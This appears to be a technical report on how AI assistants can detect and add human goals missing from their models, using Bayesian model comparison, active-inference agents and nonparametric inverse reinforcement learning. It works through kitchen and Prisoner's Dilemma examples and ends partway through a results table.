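# Structure learning and Bayesian model expansion for goals missing from an AI's model of a person

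## What it means for a goal to be missing from a model

Goal inference means using what a person does or says to work out what they are trying to achieve. Joystick-controlled robot arms, household robots and software assistants rely on it to take over part of a person's work. Usually, designers list the goals a person might have, and the system computes how well each goal explains the person's behaviour, then helps with the most probable one. A goal is missing when the person has it but the system's model cannot represent it.

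Fixed lists of goals are still the norm. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems for shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot jointly control an arm, assume a fixed set of goals known in advance. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) finds that existing goal-inference methods for robots that help without being asked need the full set of possible goals, plus labels for the goal behind each past action. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same assumption in assistance games, which are formal models of an agent helping a person whose goals only the person can observe. Agents built on large language models have no explicit list, but according to Ma and colleagues, they often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and fail to recover from them.

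Structure learning treats the model's list of possible goals itself as something to learn. Work on it comes from statistics, robotics, the computational study of how people infer each other's mental states, and active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience. To add a missing goal, a system needs a sign that one is missing and a source of candidates. Only trials on real people's goals can show whether this works outside a simulation.

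### A kitchen with two known goals

Suppose an assistant watches someone in a kitchen. Its model contains two goals, making tea and making coffee, but the person is about to feed the cat. The goal is a hidden state, which the assistant cannot observe and must infer from the person's actions. A generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) formally defines it as a joint probability distribution over both. The assistant's model has two parts, a prior and a likelihood. The prior gives the probability of each goal before the person acts, here one half each for tea and coffee. The likelihood gives the probability of each action under each goal.

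Four actions are possible at every step. Suppose each action the person takes has probability 0.10 if the goal is tea and 0.05 if it is coffee. Under the missing goal, each has probability 0.60, but the assistant's model does not include this number.

Designers seldom measure such likelihoods. They derive them from an assumption about how people choose:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all possible actions

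This is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model of choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with β times its value. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best one. The value may be the immediate reward or, in a task with several steps, the reward the action is expected to lead to; *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives both versions. With β = 1 and the other three actions equally good, the formula fits the kitchen numbers when the observed action is worth about 1.5 units more than each alternative if the goal is feeding the cat, 1.1 less if it is making tea, and 1.8 less if it is making coffee.

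*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule for a person who settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best. Of all the choice rules that meet this condition, it assumes the least beyond it, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people maximise values that include a random disturbance. Still, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that standard approaches hold β fixed.

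### How the assistant becomes sure of tea

Bayes' rule turns prior and likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each goal given what the person has done:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions)

The divisor is the model evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model assigns to the data after averaging over its hidden states (and over its parameters, if those are uncertain too).

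Each observed action is twice as probable under tea as under coffee, so each one doubles the odds of tea. After five actions, the odds are 32 to 1 and the posterior for tea is 97%. The number 32 is a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses, or two whole models, assign to the same data. Another version of the model includes cat-feeding from the start, with a prior of 1%, and gives tea and coffee 49.5% each.

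| Actions seen | Tea, two-goal list | Tea, three-goal list | Cat, three-goal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 61.7% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 18.2% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 3.7% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 0.6% | 99.3% |

The same five actions that give tea a posterior probability near one in the two-goal model give it one near zero once the third goal is included. Tea gives the five actions a probability of 0.00001, coffee gives them about 0.0000003, and the evidence for the two-goal model, the average of the two, is about 0.000005. Dividing by the evidence scales the two results up until they sum to one. If both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the posterior would be the same, because the factor cancels. Normalisation therefore compares the listed goals only with each other and discards information about how badly all of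 them fit. The update rule of Jeon and colleagues includes this step, and so does that of Fu and colleagues, where the weights on the candidate goals sum to one by construction.

Assuming that the person is more consistent makes the problem worse. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, by analysis and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. In the kitchen example, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the ratio between tea and coffee from 2 to about 4.3 per action, and the probability of tea reaches 99.9% after five actions. The added certainty comes entirely from magnifying the difference between two bad explanations.

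### Doubt about the whole list

A posterior of 97% to 3% means there is little uncertainty about which listed goal is right, but it doesn't measure whether the right goal is listed at all. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) criticises earlier robot-learning methods for not separating these two questions. Those methods keep a full probability distribution over what the person might want, but they only reason about which hypothesis is correct. In the kitchen, the assistant is maximally uncertain between tea and coffee before the first action. After five actions, that uncertainty has almost gone, but the right goal is still missing from the list.

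A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A hypothesis's posterior probability should then be read only as the probability that it is the best of those considered, according to a footnote in *From Anecdote to Evidence* (2021), a Bayesian study of software developers' personalities.

A poor fit does lower the model evidence, but low evidence alone doesn't show that the fit is poor, because a long series of observations is improbable even under the true hypothesis. Twenty cat-feeding actions, for example, have a probability of about 1 in 27,000 under the cat-feeding goal. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (2024), which plans where to drill for minerals, addresses this by adding a deliberately unrealistic null hypothesis to the geologists' list and comparing the others with it. In one of its examples, two wrong hypotheses fell below the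 null after 2 bore holes and a third after 7, while the correct one never did. When every human hypothesis is wrong, the null overtakes them all after enough bore holes.

In the kitchen example, a natural null model is a person who picks among the four actions at random, which is the choice model at β = 0. It gives five actions a probability of 0.25⁵, about 0.00098, which is 189 times the evidence for the tea-and-coffee model. The assistant could therefore detect that something is wrong without having any concept of a cat. It could not tell from this what to add, and a distracted or mistaken person might produce the same result. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* leaves it to people to invent new hypotheses.

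Checks of this sort reflect a particular view of what Bayesian statistics is for. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) rejects the idea that the posterior contains everything, and argues that good practice also includes working out what a model implies for the data and abandoning the model if those implications turn out to be wrong.

The doubt could go into the list itself, as an entry marked "something else". The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints an exchange about this idea, first published in 1962. Barnard, a statistician, objected that probabilities sum to one only if every possibility is on the list, and that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. L.J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, proposed the catch-all entry, which he thought workable as long as one can believe in good faith that it is rather improbable. Barnard asked what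 probability a penny has of landing heads given "something else". Without an answer, the entry has no likelihood and Bayes' rule can't be applied. Dennis Lindley replied that every posterior is conditional on there being nothing new, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant hypothesis tomorrow, one adds it. E.S. Pearson answered that people know about the condition at the start, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

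Lindley's reading is sound for a statistician who remembers what their beliefs are conditional on. An assistant is in a harder position because it also acts on its beliefs. Its beliefs can be conditional on the person wanting tea or coffee, but if it switches the kettle on, the kettle is on even if the person wants neither.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show how someone might add a hypothesis after seeing the evidence. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes from a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests come back positive, a result 3.2 million times as likely with a careless kitchen as with a careful one. This prompts her to think of a third explanation, contaminated test strips, which would make five positives certain.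 Even with a prior of one in a thousand, and the rest split equally between careful and careless, contaminated strips would have a posterior probability of about 86%.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't account for her change of mind, because a hypothesis outside the model in effect has probability zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore keep a catch-all, which contains every probability distribution over the evidence that no explicit hypothesis covers. They describe its probability by a set of values, where Savage would have used a single number. When a new hypothesis appears, they take its probability from the catch-all and preserve the ratios among the old hypotheses. Tea and coffee dropped from 50% to 49.5% each in the kitchen example by the same rule. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this scheme loses the classical guarantee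 that beliefs eventually merge with the true hypothesis, and offers a repaired version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

A designer who adds goals late also has to decide what to do with the old evidence. In Lindley's procedure, which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) calls by his phrase "extending the conversation", the designer gives the new model a prior and recalculates everything. The 99.3% for cat-feeding depends on this recalculation. If the assistant had discarded the record of actions and kept only its 97% for tea, it would have to start cat-feeding at 1% after the fifth action, and would need four more actions of the same kind to raise it above 90%.

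### Missing values and missing features

"Feed the cat" is easy to add once someone has thought of it. It is one more entry on an existing list, with its own row of probabilities over the same four actions, and the rest of the model can stay the same. In this report, a goal like this is a "missing value". The term also covers a goal that is an untried weighting of features the model already has.

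Robotics systems often express goals as weightings. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, writes the reward of a robot's path ξ as

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is a list of numbers describing the path, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, and w says how much the person cares about each. Learning the goal means learning w. The list φ is assumed from the start, and a person may care about something it omits. Bobu and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a cup. The person wants the cup close to the table and pushes the arm down, but the robot's model of what people might care about has no variable for distance to the table. This is a missing feature.

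Reweighting the existing features cannot make up for a missing one. Suppose two paths differ only in how high the cup travels and have the same value on every feature the robot represents. Then φ is the same for both paths, and so is w · φ for any w. The path the person wants and the path the person is trying to prevent therefore score the same under every goal the robot can express. A missing value can be added as a new point within the existing description of the world, but a missing feature requires a new variable, and somebody or something has to work out how to compute that variable from what the robot senses.

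Savage gave an example of a similar gap. When someone asks for the melting point of californium, the possible answers are all temperatures, but the metal might sublimate without melting. More careful measurement would narrow the distribution over temperatures but would never assign any probability to sublimation.

### Learning parameters and learning structure

Comparing models of different sizes requires the model evidence, and for large models the averaging behind it is intractable. Active inference, in which perception, learning and action all serve to minimise present or expected free energy, relies on a substitute. Da Costa and colleagues replace the exact posterior with an approximation Q and minimise the variational free energy:

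F = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to Q, which measures how far beliefs moved to fit the data. Accuracy is the log probability of the data, averaged over Q. F is never less than the negative log model evidence, and equals it when Q is the exact posterior. A lower attainable free energy therefore indicates a better model, subject to how well Q approximates the posterior.

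Parameter learning adjusts numbers inside a model whose variables and states stay fixed, such as how often this person opens the fridge on the way to making tea. Structure learning changes which variables, states and connections the model has. Da Costa and colleagues describe inference about hidden states as fast, parameter learning as slower and structure learning as slowest. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised structure learning*, use the same division and call the three inference, learning and selection. When a goal is missing from the model, parameter learning can do harm. The learning rule in Da Costa and colleagues adds each observation to a running count for each hidden state, in proportion to that state's posterior probability. If the assistant applies this rule after five cat-feeding actions, about 4.85 of the five counts go to tea. The model will then assign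 a slightly higher probability to getting out the cat's bowl while making tea, which reduces the misfit that might have exposed the missing goal.

A model's structure can be expanded or reduced. Model expansion adds a hidden state, a feature or a variable, and by the criterion of Da Costa and colleagues it is justified only if the gain in accuracy outweighs any rise in complexity. With exact posteriors and natural logarithms, the tea-and-coffee model has a complexity of 0.56 and an accuracy of −11.62 after five actions, so F is 12.18. Adding the cat goal with a prior of 1% raises complexity to 4.54, because the goal's probability rises from 1% to 99.3%, but it also raises accuracy to −2.61. F falls to 7.15, which gives a Bayes factor of about 152 for the larger model. The random chooser still does slightly better, with an F of 6.93, because the enlarged model began with 99% of its prior on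 the wrong goals, but one more cat-feeding action reverses the order. Model reduction removes states or parameters that the data do not support, and the smaller model can be scored without fitting it again. Reduction alone could not have added the cat goal, because it can only remove goals already in the model. It becomes useful for missing goals when the model starts out larger than it needs to be, or when expansion has added more than the evidence supports.

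## Active-inference agents that model another person

In active inference, a goal is a probability distribution over the outcomes an agent expects and seeks. Many papers write this preference distribution as C. The agent has it in addition to its beliefs about how the world works, and acts to make outcomes match it. An agent that wants to reach the bottom-right corner of a grid gives that corner a high probability under C, wherever it believes it is.

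Two recent systems extend active inference to agents that model someone else. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent separate beliefs and preferences for its partner, so that it can plan around what the partner will do. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues, 2026), the agent also gives weight to the partner's welfare. In both, the partner is another artificial agent in a simulation, and neither system was tested on people.

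### Goals as preference distributions

Knowing an agent's destination is not enough to predict its behaviour, because the same destination can correspond to different preference distributions. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it over several. They also compare a single fixed distribution with a sequence of distributions, one per time step, that leads the agent through intermediate squares. Ten agents of each kind had 200 episodes to learn to cross a 3×3 grid. With hard goals and intermediate squares, all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without intermediate squares, at least 60% succeeded in most episodes, but success fell sharply around episode 50.

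Agents choose actions by their expected free energy, which combines preferred outcomes with information:

G(action) = −E[ln P(outcome | C)] − expected information gain

Lower values are better. The first term is small when the action will probably lead to outcomes preferred under C, and the second lowers the total for actions that should reduce the agent's uncertainty about hidden states or its model's parameters. Torresan and colleagues, whose agents have preferences over states, write the quantity as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Risk is the divergence between the states an action should lead to and the preferred states, ambiguity is how unclear the resulting observations would be, and novelty is how much the agent would learn about its model's parameters.

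Both systems turn G into choice probabilities using the Boltzmann rule, with −G in place of value. If we ignore information gain, multiplying the log preferences by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant, so an observer can't easily tell whether an agent has strong preferences or chooses consistently. The rule also treats every agent as rational given its model. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, attributes unexpected behaviour to mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong model assumptions.

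When an observer has to infer someone's goal, the goal is a hidden state, and each of its values selects a different preference distribution. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents that must press a red or a blue button together. Each agent updates its beliefs about which button is the joint goal by watching the other move. An agent that knows the goal will take a less efficient path if this makes its intention easier for the other to infer.

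Suppose, in a simplified version of this task, that a helper can press red, press blue, or wait and watch, and picks the action with the lowest expected free energy. If the partner's goal is red, the preference distribution gives probability 0.80 to a red light, 0.05 to a blue light and 0.15 to neither. If the goal is blue, the first two numbers swap. When the two goals are equally probable, pressing either button has an expected free energy of 1.61. For waiting, the figure is 1.90 before counting what the helper would learn. If watching would reveal the goal with certainty, the helper subtracts an information gain of ln 2 (about 0.69), which leaves 1.20, so it waits. Once the helper is 90% sure the goal is red, pressing red has an expected free energy of 0.50 and waiting has at least 1.57, so it presses red.

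Suppose the partner wants both lights off and is standing by the red button to guard it. The helper takes this as evidence for red and presses the red button. Its information gain measures only how much it would learn about whether the goal is red or blue, and by then it has little left to learn about that. Minimizing expected free energy can lead an agent to find out which of the hidden states in its model is true, but it doesn't reward discovering that the model lacks a state, so an agent could seek information as actively as its model allows and still never look for the missing goal.

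### Planning around a partner's beliefs

Pitliya and colleagues criticise *Interactive inference* for assuming that both agents have the same goal. They also criticise earlier active-inference work on cooperation more generally for assuming that agents share a model. Their own agent, the focal agent, has four separate sets of beliefs, about itself, the world, the partner's state (such as its location), and what the partner believes about the world. The focal agent can therefore know that an apple is gone while representing the partner as believing it is still there.

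To choose an action, the focal agent builds a tree of possible futures. It first scores each of the partner's possible actions by expected free energy under the partner's preferences, written Cᵒ, and calculates how each action would change the partner's beliefs. It uses the information from that change to update its own beliefs about the world, then scores its own actions under its own preferences, Cᶠ. For each pair of actions, it predicts what it would observe and what the partner would observe, basing the partner's observations on the partner's presumed location and its own picture of the world. Finally, it passes the scores back up the tree, averages over the partner's possible actions and chooses its own action.

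The focal agent uses the partner's preferences only to predict the partner's moves. Its own score includes only its own preferences, Cᶠ, so any cooperation comes from anticipating the partner rather than from valuing the partner's success.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this with two tasks on a 3×3 grid, in which agents planned three steps ahead. In the first, two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest path for both runs through the centre, and agents that enter the same square are stuck there permanently. Neither agent prefers to avoid collisions. When both planned without modelling the other, they met in the centre and got stuck. When one of them modelled its partner, it predicted that the partner would take the centre and went round it.

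The second task has apples in the top and bottom rows. Both agents know of one in the bottom-right corner, which is equally far from each of them and which only one can eat. When neither agent had a model of its partner, both headed for that apple and one got nothing. When an agent had such a model, it predicted that its partner would take the known apple and headed for a square that might have another, and both agents ate. These results illustrate single scenarios. Pitliya and colleagues leave averages over many random runs and statistical comparisons to future work.

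In both tasks, the experimenters gave the focal agent the right Cᵒ from the start. Pitliya and colleagues write that their agents assumed knowledge of the other agent's goals and used fixed models of that agent. Separate models allow a partner to want something different from the focal agent, but someone has to specify what the partner wants. In goal-inference terms, the focal agent considers only one possible goal for its partner and gives it a probability of one.

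If the goal of the partner in the swapping task were to stay in the centre, the focal agent would observe the partner's position correctly at every step but still predict that it was about to leave for the far corner. The planner also prunes partner actions to which it assigns a low probability. This saves computation but could remove the actions that a partner with a different goal would take.

### Caring about the partner's payoff

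Albarracin and colleagues do infer something about the partner's values. Their agents play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's current choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The state of the world is one of these four joint outcomes, and the agent observes it directly.

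Each agent has a model of itself and a structurally matched model of its partner, with the same states, the same transitions and the same link from states to observations. The idea comes from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by running their own mental machinery with different settings. Here, four numbers describe the partner: a bias towards cooperating, a tendency to reciprocate, a precision that works like β, and an empathy weight for how much the partner cares about the agent's points. Together they give the probability that the partner cooperates:

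P(cooperate) = σ(precision × (bias + reciprocity × history + empathy shift))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and history summarises past play.

The agent begins with many guesses about its partner's profile, called particles, each a complete set of the four numbers. After every round, it updates the particles' weights by Bayes' rule. It then mixes the resulting prediction with a default one, which assumes the partner is only pursuing points, given past play. A reliability score between 0 and 1 determines how much weight each prediction gets, and the score rises as the particles concentrate on a narrow range of profiles.

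The agent then chooses its own move by a social expected free energy:

G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

λ is the agent's own empathy weight, and stays fixed throughout. At 0 the agent considers only its own points, and at 1 only the partner's. A further term rewards moves that should reveal more about the partner's four numbers. Each agent also has a C vector based on the payoffs, but the score for each action uses the payoffs themselves.

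The effect of λ follows from the point values. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating earns the agent 1 + q fewer points on average than defecting and earns its partner 4 − q more. With the agent's points weighted by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ, cooperating has the higher expected value when λ exceeds (1 + q)/5, leaving aside information gain and randomness in the choice. This threshold rises from 0.2 when the partner is certain to defect (q = 0) to 0.4 when the partner is certain to cooperate (q = 1).

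In the simulations, pairs of agents with sufficiently high and similar empathy weights (λ) settled into mutual cooperation. When the weights differed widely, the less empathic agent exploited the other. Pairs with λ = 0 could infer the partner's profile in the same way but stayed in mutual defection, so better prediction didn't produce concern for the partner. The effect of learning about the partner on cooperation is less certain. In the February 2026 version, it slightly reduced cooperation, for instance from 45.0% to 43.2% at λ = 0.2, but in the later revision, with corrected analyses, it modestly increased cooperation near the threshold.

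The agent takes both players' payoffs as given, but changing them can greatly affect how often it cooperates. In a simplified setting without learning, agents with λ = 0.3 that looked one move ahead cooperated in 78% of rounds under the standard payoffs. When Albarracin and colleagues reduced the temptation to defect and changed the other payoffs to 3, 1 and 2, the same agents cooperated in 17% of rounds. In this setting, the payoffs had more influence than most of what the agent can learn about its partner.

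Albarracin and colleagues also matched an agent with λ = 0.6 against partners with fixed strategies, for 100 rounds each. The agent cooperated in 97–100% of rounds with every partner, including one that always defected. Against that partner, the agent earned nothing and the partner earned 5 points a round, even though the agent's predictions were almost perfect (mean squared error 0.001). Cooperating was correct under the agent's own scoring, in which cooperating with a certain defector scores 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and defecting scores 1.0.

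### Partners outside the model

Matched models let the agent represent partners who differ in how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent or empathic they are, but not partners who value the four outcomes differently. In the empathy model, the agent infers the partner's "valuation", meaning the weight the partner puts on the agent's points. The partner's own gain from each outcome comes from the payoff table.

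A partner might want the organisers of the game to pay out as few points as possible. Her best move is always to defect, because this lowers the total whatever the other player does. The agent would learn to predict her as well as it predicted the defector in the simulation, since her moves are identical. With λ = 0.6 it would then keep cooperating in order to give her 5 points a round, which makes the total payout 5 instead of the 2 that mutual defection would produce. The agent's concern for her would lead it to act against what she wants, and its correct predictions of her moves would produce no error to reveal this. Her goal is a missing value, since the model could express it with one more set of preferences over the same four outcomes. If a partner cared how long the game lasts or who is watching, the model would also need a new variable, so the goal would involve a missing feature.

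Other partners would be harder to predict, and the model's poor fit may go undetected. Suppose someone repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects, and the model's summary of past play doesn't capture the pattern. The model can then do no better than predict cooperation with a probability of two thirds in every round. After 99 rounds, the observed moves are about 270 times as probable under this prediction as under a coin toss, so the comparison with a random chooser that exposed the gap in the kitchen wouldn't reveal the problem here. The reliability score doesn't help either, because it measures how far the particles have converged, and they can converge on the best of a set of poor descriptions.

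Neither system can expand its model. The empathy model can move probability among profiles described by the same four numbers, and the theory-of-mind framework, as tested, doesn't learn about the partner's preferences.

Both groups acknowledge parts of this. Albarracin and colleagues list "similar models" among their limitations, say the ultimate goal is to model agents with disparate models, and propose studying different degrees of overlap between those models. They mention structure learning only as a way lasting concern for others might develop. Pitliya and colleagues propose learning a partner's model, preferences and capabilities from experience, possibly with Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of how often one thing has followed another.

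*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) already uses such counts in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players sometimes make a move they didn't intend. The partner's intention, to cooperate or defect, is a hidden state, and the agent counts how it changes from round to round. The agent can therefore forgive a defection that was probably a mistake. If one move in ten goes wrong and the agent was 95% sure that its partner meant to cooperate, it is still 68% sure after seeing a defection. When 5% of moves went wrong, these intention-inferring agents sustained more cooperation than agents that took moves at face value. But between error rates of 10% and 15%, cooperation between two intention-inferring agents collapsed to about a quarter of rounds.

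The tallies change the probabilities of existing intentions, so this is parameter learning. A third intention would need a new state, which the procedure doesn't create. An agent that can attribute surprising moves to execution errors can also explain away some of the evidence that its list of intentions is too short.

Designers would face a similar problem with the agent's own goals. According to Torresan and colleagues, designers must specify the preference distribution in advance because active-inference agents generally can't learn which outcomes they should prefer, though the paper cites possible exceptions.

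Albarracin and colleagues state that their study involved no human participants. As a later step, they propose measuring trust, satisfaction and coordination in cooperative games between people and AI. To test for missing goals, the experimenters would also have to include people who want something that the payoff table leaves out.

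## Inverse reinforcement learning with no fixed number of goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores states or actions, from recordings of a person's behaviour. Most methods assume that a single reward function explains all the recordings. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) points out that a single function cannot accurately explain recordings of several people, or of one person pursuing several goals. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning fits several reward functions and infers which one applies to each recording.

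The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early method that grouped recordings in this way. The designer no longer had to name the goals but still had to set their number in advance. Since 2012, some researchers have replaced the fixed number with a prior that always assigns some probability to a goal that has not yet appeared.

### A prior with room for another goal

The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over mixtures that sets no limit on the number of components. Here, each component is a goal. The concentration parameter α controls how readily new goals appear, and each new goal is drawn from the base distribution G₀.

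The Chinese restaurant process describes the same prior one episode at a time. Customers enter a restaurant with endless tables, and each either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes a new one. If episodes are the customers and goals are the tables, then after n episodes:

P(existing goal k) = nₖ ÷ (n + α)

P(new goal) = α ÷ (n + α)

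where nₖ is the number of earlier episodes with goal k.

Suppose the kitchen assistant has watched 99 episodes, 50 of making tea and 49 of making coffee, and α = 1. The prior for the next episode is 50% tea, 49% coffee and 1% a new goal. Cat-feeding also had a prior of 1% in the three-goal list, but a designer had to think of that goal in advance.

Barnard objected that an entry marked "something else" had no likelihood. The base distribution provides one, because the probability of the actions under a new goal is their average probability over the goals G₀ could supply. Suppose G₀ spreads its probability evenly over 20 goals. Cat-feeding gives each observed action a probability of 0.60, and each of the other 19 goals gives it 0.05. Five cat-feeding actions then have a probability of about 0.0039 under "new goal". The posterior for a new goal is 88%, compared with 99.3% when cat-feeding was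 on the list, because the assistant doesn't know which new goal to expect. The assistant can add cat-feeding only if G₀ includes it.

The prior probability of a new goal falls as the record grows. After 9,999 episodes it is 0.01%. The assistant then needs seven cat-feeding actions, instead of four, before a new goal becomes more probable than tea and coffee combined. A person who followed the rule exactly, with α = 1, would on average show about five goals in the first 100 episodes and about two more in the next 900.

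This suits someone with settled habits better than someone whose goals change late. If the person in the kitchen gets a cat after episode 99 and feeds it in each of the next ten episodes, the prior probability of cat-feeding in the following episode is only 9%, while tea still has 45%. The rule ignores the order of episodes, so rearranging them leaves the probability of a grouping unchanged, a property Michini and How call exchangeability in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A goal the person dropped years ago therefore counts as much as one they pursued in as many episodes this week.

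Raising α to 10 increases the prior probability of a new goal after 99 episodes to about 9%, but it also raises the expected number of goals in the first 100 episodes to about 24. A designer could instead set a maximum number of goals and leave some slots empty. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the intention change at every step of a demonstration, but it chooses among a fixed number of intentions, so it cannot add a new goal.

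### Two designs from 2012

Michini and How applied the prior within a demonstration, a recording of the states someone passed through and the actions they took. Each state-action pair is a customer, and each table is a subgoal, a single state that earns a reward while all others earn nothing. This splits a long errand into several simple goals, whereas earlier methods required one complicated reward function. The likelihood is the Boltzmann rule, but in their notation α is the rationality parameter and η is the concentration parameter.

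In one test, a simulated demonstrator on a grid of 400 squares visited three subgoals and then returned to its starting square, which was the fourth subgoal. Three existing methods that fit a single reward function failed to reproduce the demonstrator's choices because its goal kept changing. Michini and How's method found all four subgoals. They left demonstrations by people to future work.

To save computation, the method considers only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals. This assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal. But an assistant has to help before the person reaches a subgoal, when it may not yet be a candidate. If the person never reaches it, for example because a shelf is too high, it never becomes a candidate.

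Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* uses a Chinese restaurant process to group whole demonstrations. Each demonstration has a single reward function, defined as a weighting of given features, and demonstrations in the same group share it. The method can therefore pool evidence from several short demonstrations.

They tested it on three simulated drivers with different styles, such as keeping to the left lane at high speed or deliberately hitting other cars. The method found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior over rewards. Planning with the learned reward functions lost about 0.35 units of value compared with planning with the drivers' own. An older clustering method with a limit of three groups, the true number, found 2.2 on average and lost 4.53 units because it became stuck in poor groupings. Raising the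 limit to six reduced its loss to 0.89, so allowing extra groups helped even when the true number was known.

Choi and Kim also collected three demonstrations from each of four players of the game *Mario Bros*, but they do not say whether the players were people or programs. Their method sorted the twelve demonstrations into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's demonstrations with the expert's, which they count as the only error. It also split the enemy killer's demonstrations between two groups, which they do not count as an error. That split would matter for an assistant too, because the assistant would treat one player's unchanged goal as two.

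The prior probability that a new player's first demonstration comes from a novel reward function is α ÷ (α + M), where M is the number of earlier demonstrations. To calculate the posterior quickly, Choi and Kim replace the average over G₀ with the one reward function that best combines fit to the new demonstration with probability under the prior. This shortcut favours new reward functions. In the kitchen example, it would use cat-feeding alone instead of averaging over all 20 possible goals, making the likelihood of a new goal 20 times higher.

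### How a sampler adds a goal

Checking every grouping is impractical, since there are about 52 trillion ways to group just 20 demonstrations. A sampler instead starts with a guess and repeatedly redraws each unknown quantity, given the current values of the others. In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath published an implementation that builds directly on Choi and Kim's model (*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*).

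The test environment is a 10×10 grid containing coloured objects. Sixteen yes-or-no features describe each square by the colours of its nearest and second-nearest objects. A goal is a list w of 16 weights, one for each feature. The Boltzmann rule, with β fixed at 5, gives the probability of a demonstration.

Each pass through the data, called a sweep, has two steps. In the assignment step, the sampler takes a demonstration out of its group and scores every existing goal:

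score of goal k = number of other demonstrations with goal k × P(demonstration | wₖ)

It also draws a new list of weights at random from G₀, here a normal distribution centred on zero, and scores that too:

score of a new goal = α × P(demonstration | w_new)

The sampler then picks one of these goals at random, with each goal's probability proportional to its score. A goal with no demonstrations left has a count of zero, so the sampler can't choose it again.

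In the weight step, the sampler adds a little random noise to each goal's weights. It then multiplies the prior probability of the new weights by the probability of the group's demonstrations under those weights. If this product is higher than it was with the old weights, the sampler accepts the change. If it is lower, the sampler accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. Repeating this step moves a rough first guess towards weights that fit the group.

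Katupilla and Lakshminath set α to 5 in their main experiments. With 19 other demonstrations, this gives a new goal a prior probability of 21%. A randomly drawn goal scores higher than an existing goal with nine other demonstrations only if it makes the actions more than 1.8 times as probable as the existing goal does.

The sampler can detect a missing goal only by drawing a random candidate that explains a demonstration well enough compared with the goals it already has. Most random lists of 16 weights will explain a given demonstration badly, so the sampler may need many sweeps to draw a usable candidate, even when the goal behind the demonstration clearly doesn't fit the existing groups.

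Fixing β also affects which goals the sampler treats as new. Suppose the person pursues a familiar goal less carefully because they are tired. The sampler can't lower β for that demonstration, but smaller reward weights have much the same effect, so it may add a "new" goal that is only the old one with smaller weights.

### Recovering two and three simulated goals

In the main experiment, ten simulated demonstrations came from an agent that liked red objects and disliked blue ones, and ten from an agent with the opposite preferences. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the recovered groups match the true ones, with a score of 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

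| Run | True goals | Goals found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5, 500 sweeps | 2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| α = 1, 3 or 5, 300 sweeps | 2 | 3 | 0.458 |
| α = 7, 300 sweeps | 2 | 4 | 0.667 |
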